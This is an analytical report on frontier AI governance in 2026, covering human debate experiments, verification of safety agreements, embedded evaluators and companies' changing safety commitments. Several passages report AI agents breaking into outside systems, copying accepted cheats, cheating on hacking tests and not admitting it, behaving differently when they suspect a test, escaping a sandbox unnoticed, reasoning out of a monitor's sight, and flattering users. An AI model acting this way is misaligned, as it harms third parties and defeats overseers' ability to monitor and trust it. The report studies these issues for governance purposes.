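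In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, proposed studying debate before AI was good enough to take part, by having people play all the roles. Two people who know a subject would argue in front of a judge who doesn't, with one of them defending a false answer. Researchers could measure how often the judge is right, whether some people are better judges than others, whether training helps, and whether a good judge of one subject is also a good judge of another. Irving and Askell thought machine-learning researchers would need help with this work because designing experiments on people is a separate skill.

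The first results were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people difficult questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed. Some participants also saw written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, and adding rebuttals in a second study didn't help either.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could question the debaters over several rounds, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from the passage. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had no help.

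Several things changed between the early studies and the later ones, so it's hard to say which made the difference. All the studies used questions whose answers were in a text the debaters could quote. An argument over whether a new AI system is safe has no such text to settle it, so the results may not carry over.

These studies do show that Irving and Askell were right about the need for experiments on people. Nobody could have learned from a model alone that one format of debate helps human judges and another doesn't. But the people who ran the studies were mostly researchers in machine learning and language technology, which suggests that such researchers can learn to do at least some of this work.

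### Whose values, and how much risk

Even perfect knowledge of what people want can leave a developer without an answer. Suppose a model can respond to questions about self-medication by refusing, by answering with warnings or by answering plainly. Three equally large groups of users rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Refuse | Warn | Answer plainly |
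| Group 2 | Warn | Answer plainly | Refuse |
| Group 3 | Answer plainly | Refuse | Warn |

Suppose three equally large groups of users disagree about whether a model should refuse a request, answer with a warning, or answer plainly. Two groups prefer refusing to warning, one of them because it can't stand being lectured. Two prefer warning to answering plainly, and two prefer answering plainly to refusing. Whichever option the developer picks, a majority would rather have a different one. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this problem. Surveying more users doesn't solve it, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the preferences and decide whether people who never use the product should have a say.

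Value judgments can also go unnoticed in technical choices. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers had it predict what each patient would cost and treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. Measurement revealed it only after somebody asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

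Machine-learning expertise does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that workers should face at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year from their job, and sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. An employer can use statistics to check whether a factory is within these limits, but the tenfold difference between them comes from a judgment about what people owe to those who never agreed to the danger.

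OpenAI made a similar choice after the break-in. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Engineers can estimate how many experiments this rule will interrupt needlessly, but they can't calculate how many interruptions are justified to protect another company's systems. Hugging Face, which bore much of the harm, had no part in setting the earlier rules.

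### How much better engineering can absorb

A machine-learning researcher could fairly reply that much of this is unfinished engineering. OpenAI's response to the break-in consists largely of stronger isolation, wider monitoring, and training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. The company eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown, so that nobody on call has to make the decision that staff made on 27 June. Vaid also suggests technical changes, such as a system that could mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in the experiments without any of these changes, so training alone may prevent much of the copying.

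This reply seems right about a large share of the technical causes, but it works less well for the decisions around them. Somebody still has to extend the monitors to internal tests, pay for them and accept the delay when they go off. OpenAI says its new precautions have come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and it adopted them only after an accident. Its plan also includes changes that no model can make, such as naming the teams that must respond to an incident and the people who can approve a restart.

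System safety is also a branch of engineering, so a company could hire people who know it. The field has the best evidence of practical value, though not from AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying Leveson's method to the reliability of a service. Google judged in hindsight that knowing earlier about the defects they found would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. The company's reliability engineers later adopted Leveson's wider framework, according to an article they published with USENIX, a computing association. Mylius found that frontier developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

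Social science has contributed some specific findings. Drawing on the idea from human conformity research that approval spreads rule-breaking, Vaid predicted that agents would copy accepted cheats more than rejected ones, and they did, by a wide margin. The debate experiments gave developers a reason to prefer one way of consulting human judges over another. Neither finding has yet been shown to prevent an accident.

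The case for sociotechnical evaluation is mostly about what ordinary tests leave out. Weidinger and colleagues showed that few evaluations looked beyond the model, but identifying missing tests doesn't show how much harm they would prevent. There is even less evidence of how much harm philosophy and political theory would prevent. These fields can explain why a survey won't settle whose preferences should take priority, a choice developers make even if they ignore both fields.

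## Why agreements must be checked, and what can be checked

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would monitor its internal tests more closely and stop them sooner. These precautions cost money and take time. A rival deciding whether to adopt similar ones can't see from outside whether OpenAI has kept its word, and OpenAI can't see what the rival does either.

### What an unseen promise is worth

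In the assurance game, with the payoffs used earlier, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Suppose developer A puts that chance at 40%, and its rival B then promises to be careful.

B wants A to believe its promise to be careful whether or not B means it. Even if B plans to rush, it benefits from A's trust, because rushing brings 2 against a careful rival and only 1 against another rusher. Since B would make the promise either way, A learns nothing from it and still rushes. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about unenforced agreements in 1990. In practice promises have some effect, since people dislike lying and companies have reputations to protect, but a developer that fears a catastrophe may want more than a promise.

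Now suppose an inspector visits B. The inspector catches 80% of developers that rush and wrongly accuses 10% of those that are careful. If the inspector finds nothing wrong, the chance that B is careful rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 75\%,$$

and A does better by being careful. With these numbers, an inspector who caught just over 40% of rushers would be good enough. One who caught only 30% would leave A at 46%, and A would still rush.

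Even if both developers are always careful, inspecting each once a year gives a 65% chance of at least one false accusation within five years. An agreement can survive a false accusation if the two sides already trust each other. If A was 90% sure that B was careful, an accusation lowers that to 53%, which is just enough for A to stay careful.

How close a real inspector could come to these error rates depends on whether they inspect the chips and electricity used to make a model, how the company works, or how the finished model behaves.

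### Counting chips

Large training runs are hard to hide. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days.}$$

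That is about a month on 100,000 chips, which would draw about 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a site that big, the electricity supplier knows how much power it uses, and only a few companies make the chips. But a patient developer could do the same run in ten months on 10,000 chips. At 14 megawatts, the site would look like many other data centres. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same run gets easier to hide every year.

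Photographs and electricity bills don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and that the developer keep a log of its training. An inspector could then pick some chips, read their records and check that the log accounted for them. If a secret run used 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, an inspector who picked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from that run. Inspections would miss a secret run on unregistered chips, so somebody also has to track chips from the factory onwards.

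Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in the 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI by combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff, including whistleblowers. But they warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

Even a perfect register of chips would miss some kinds of progress. METR, which had studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason. METR's best guess was that AI was speeding up the research.

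### The tests that went underground

Arms control faced a similar problem in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust that other countries can detect, but the seismographs of the time couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year. The Soviet government, which suspected that the inspections were a cover for spying, was offering three at most.

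They settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed most underground tests. It had no inspections, because each country could watch for the banned tests from outside the others' borders. Radioactive fallout fell sharply, but weapons testing moved underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

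A limit on recursive self-improvement could fall short in the same way. Amodei wants legal speed limits that would prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. States could most easily enforce a limit on giant training runs, which are the nearest equivalent of tests in the atmosphere. But if faster progress comes from AI agents writing code and testing ideas in smaller experiments, a developer could obey that limit and still speed up. The limit might still be worth having, as the treaty was, but it wouldn't achieve its supporters' main goal.

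The speed-up can be measured directly, but not very precisely. METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If an agreement had capped the rate at 1.5 times the earlier one, METR could not have established whether Anthropic was complying. The estimate also applied mainly to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and METR's staff disagreed about parts of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. This uncertainty arose even with a willing company, and a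 hostile state would presumably share less information.

The nuclear test ban is a more hopeful precedent for research into measuring compliance. Seismologists got better at telling explosions from earthquakes, and in 1996 negotiators agreed on a ban on all nuclear tests, backed by a worldwide network of sensors. The ban has never taken effect because some of the states that must ratify it haven't. Unlike an underground explosion, which always shakes the ground, an AI experiment on a few thousand chips may leave no trace outside the building, in which case inspectors would have to go inside to check.

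### How a company works

Outsiders can learn a little about a company's safety practices from what it publishes. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI used public disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to piece together a picture of a typical frontier developer. They then looked for hazards in it using methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. They found no one named in the public record as holding some important powers, including the power to pause a model. One named role could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was finished, but they found no role responsible for withdrawing the model afterwards.

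Somebody inside each company may well have these jobs. From public documents alone, an inspector can't tell a missing practice from an undisclosed one.

Practices can also look better on a checklist than they are. OpenAI said its monitoring covered about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, but the review arrived about 30 minutes later, so an agent could have finished its work, and a colleague could have accepted its code, before anyone saw a warning. Human reviewers also read the agent's own explanation of what it had done and tended to agree with it. An inspector who asked only whether the company had monitoring and human review would have missed both weaknesses.

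It helps to have the same examiner assess several rivals, because each can then learn something about the others without seeing their secrets. METR tried this in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

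### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can see far more than a visiting one, although the terms vary. The table compares two arrangements from autumn 2026, one with METR and one with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The details for METR come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The details for Apollo come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

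| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, and selects the staff Apollo speaks to |
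| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

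The companies choose their evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money still needs their permission to do its job. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

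METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that, while drafting and editing their report on the Hugging Face incident, they worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this shaped their judgement calls. They said the report still left out nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI didn't have to demand anything for this worry to influence the report. An evaluator appointed by a regulator would have less reason to worry about losing access.

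New evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review. This may be a sensible way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives evaluators who want to move up a tier a reason to please the company they are evaluating.

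OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. The company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Transluce, another of its four assessors, can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves. Mother Jones takes this as a reason to doubt that the assessments are independent at all. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, and hopes the pilot leads to the fuller access. Both views seem fair, because an assessor with limited access can still find a serious problem, but a clean report from one is weaker evidence that no such problem exists.

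The companies have secrets worth protecting, and evaluators may work for several of them. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own staff watch embedded teams, or barring a person from working at two companies at once. McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November report partly on safety grounds, arguing that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

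In principle, a rival could do without those details if a trustworthy person who had seen them confirmed that Anthropic was keeping its side of a bargain, much as investors rely on an auditor who has seen the accounts. Anthropic draws a comparison with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits it is imperfect. One difference is that a large bank gets whole teams of resident examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

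### Testing a model that suspects a test

Checking a model's behaviour needs less access to the company, at least once the model is on sale. Even rivals can check each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in tests published in August 2025, for which they gave each other access with some safety filters relaxed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that neither found serious misalignment, but that some of OpenAI's models were more willing to help with misuse, while Claude models often flattered users. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

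The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release. It looked for cheating in hacking tests and found that all five models it examined had cheated. When asked about it afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to find cheating may have missed some, and undetected cheating can make a model look more capable than it is.

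A model that recognises a test may also make itself look safer than it is. In December 2026 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on its recent tests of unreleased models. In one, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. (The figure also appears in a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).)

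An invented example shows how much this could distort a result. A model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but in only 0.5% of tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects 13% of the tests it takes, testers will measure a rate of 4.4%, close to the true 5%, but if it suspects 96% of them, they will measure 0.7%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 0.7% figure without correcting it.

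Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently as a result, and one that had the same suspicion in ordinary use might behave well there too. The best evidence comes from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025 and openly showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that awareness. Misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so its awareness explained some of its good results but not all of them.

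The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a spring 2026 figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview. The 13%, 29% and 96% figures should not be read as a trend, because the tests and definitions differed. The 13% counts only cases where the model challenged the tester or refused to go on, while the later figures include private reasoning.

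Monitoring a model in real use avoids some of these problems, but it is also getting harder. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what they can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, even though its safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

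Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a different weakness, because the more a model can do without writing, the less there is for them to read. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

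### A low risk, with low confidence

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. METR gave its opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

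METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. In the earlier example, this would be a clean report from an inspector who may catch too few rushers. It should raise a rival's trust a little, but perhaps not enough for restraint to make sense. METR's main reason for agreeing may not last, because two weeks later it reported that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

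The review was fairly light. METR did not yet have employee-like access and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, examples withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The speed-up was also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress hadn't accelerated much, but that the scores of unreleased models made this argument hard to maintain.

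Better access alone would not have been enough, because evaluators can only report what they know how to measure. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, and one of its members, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, said afterwards that good methods for overseeing groups of AI agents were lacking. Machine-learning researchers may be able to develop such methods, but they would need to test them on records of real incidents, and the companies that hold those records currently decide who sees them.

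## What AI companies have promised and done voluntarily

Where no law requires a precaution, an AI company chooses what to promise. Most written promises are in the companies' safety frameworks, which tend to have the same structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every framework it studied names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The company commits to testing whether its models are close to a threshold and, if they are, to protecting the weights from theft and making the model harder to misuse.

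Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these "if-then commitments" to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, thought critics should worry less about a framework's lack of rigour and more about whether the company keeps revising it and settles the open questions. Repeated revision is a sensible way to develop a test, but it suits a promise less well, because a rival that plans around a promise needs it to stay the same.

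### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies could set their own thresholds, but the commitments included no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead.

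About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and took another six months to finish it.

The promise to stop soon became conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that one company's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

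### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the easiest to track over time because the company dates and explains each revision. This table draws on Anthropic's public log and the changelog in the policy's latest version.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests; full evaluations every six months instead of every three |
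| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define each safety level one step ahead |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The stricter security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, separating Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't list |
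| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another change to the AI research threshold; at least 200 employees see unredacted risk reports, instead of nearly all staff |

Much of this revision is ordinary maintenance, but some changes loosened a rule just before or after it became inconvenient. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic released its first model under that standard. Version 2.0 doubled the time between evaluations after Anthropic had finished a round three days late. The company explained that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over good ones. It also volunteered that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities,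 a flaw outsiders would have struggled to discover.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, though a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

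Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends strict precautions for the whole industry but says of them, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It explains this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, saying it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

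An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving highly capable models or better safeguards elsewhere:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
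| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better precaution, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix has no firm commitment for the situation of most concern in models of racing, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover. The second commitment is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic were 90% sure about each of five competitors, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 59% sure about all five. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

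In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses the company of more or less giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits earlier versions of the policy with results including stronger safeguards, similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and state laws that require such frameworks.

Whether a conditional promise is worse than an unconditional one depends on the game the companies are in. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, if a company is careful whatever its rivals do, they lose nothing by rushing, so it does better to make its care depend on theirs. An unconditional promise is better in an assurance game because it would reassure rivals. Anthropic gave up some of that reassurance before it had to, since its own policy describes the world of reckless competitors as one that "has not yet arisen".

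The new version added duties that Anthropic has so far met. Anthropic published the risk report it had promised for the summer. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that searches for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. But the policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Anthropic's shares started trading the same day.

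### The statement and the first pauses

In July 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

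The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 people signed the appeal. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Their comments show that they could sign without agreeing on much. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The signatures are good evidence that frontier developers want a way to slow the research, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

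OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year, but three years later they had no such agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement within hours, and both soon paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

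Some people in the industry credited the statement for the pauses, but the incidents alone could explain them. A company whose agents have attacked another organization's or person's computers has to consider lawyers, customers and regulators as well as its employees' opinions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

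### Nine hours in September

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety, he warned of human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. With elections less than two months away, members of Congress began pressing their leaders to do something about AI.

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he warned that AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments work with the industry to control the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek international coordination. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

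*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. At half past twelve, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released that day, he also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through.

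Altman made the strongest statement about what a company could do by itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't observe how fast OpenAI could otherwise have gone, so it would be hard for them to tell whether the company had slowed down.

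David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". (Regulatory capture is when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.) Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

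### The White House Accord

On 29 September the President and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of checks they agreed to:

- internal controls on their models, including controls to stop a model hacking into systems
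- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which sees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

None of these restricts how fast a company develops AI. The Accord isn't legally enforceable. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each of the six companies could pass a different test. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

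The President called the agreement "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks congratulated the companies on "accepting responsibility". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the Accord describes could have raised the same warnings, but whether it changed anything would have depended on its power to stop the work.

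### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had recently left the company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

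Bengio's advice conflicts with Amodei's Race to the Top, which relies on pressure from safety-minded recruits. If those people leave, the industry loses that pressure, along with the employees most likely to notice a danger and object. But staff who stay may improve the reputation of a company that overrules them, and useful safety work can help it sell a more powerful model.

The events of 2026 offer some support to each side. The 1,200 signatures attracted attention because the signers still worked at the companies, and their employers endorsed the statement the same day. Coxon's resignation came shortly before the chief executives' statements and helped get Congress to discuss AI safety. The effect of either event is hard to isolate because the break-ins were also drawing attention to AI safety throughout. Mass departures could also take the most staff from the more careful companies,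 if only those companies employ many people who would take Bengio's advice.

### The autumn's new models

After their public agreement in September, the companies still released models that were ready. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Eight days later, a comparison by the research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

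Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index of capabilities, five points above the previous record. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this release added about four months of normal progress. If the companies had started to slow down, it wasn't yet visible in their products. This doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, because the companies had probably done much of the work before September, and Altman had said that progress would stay rapid.

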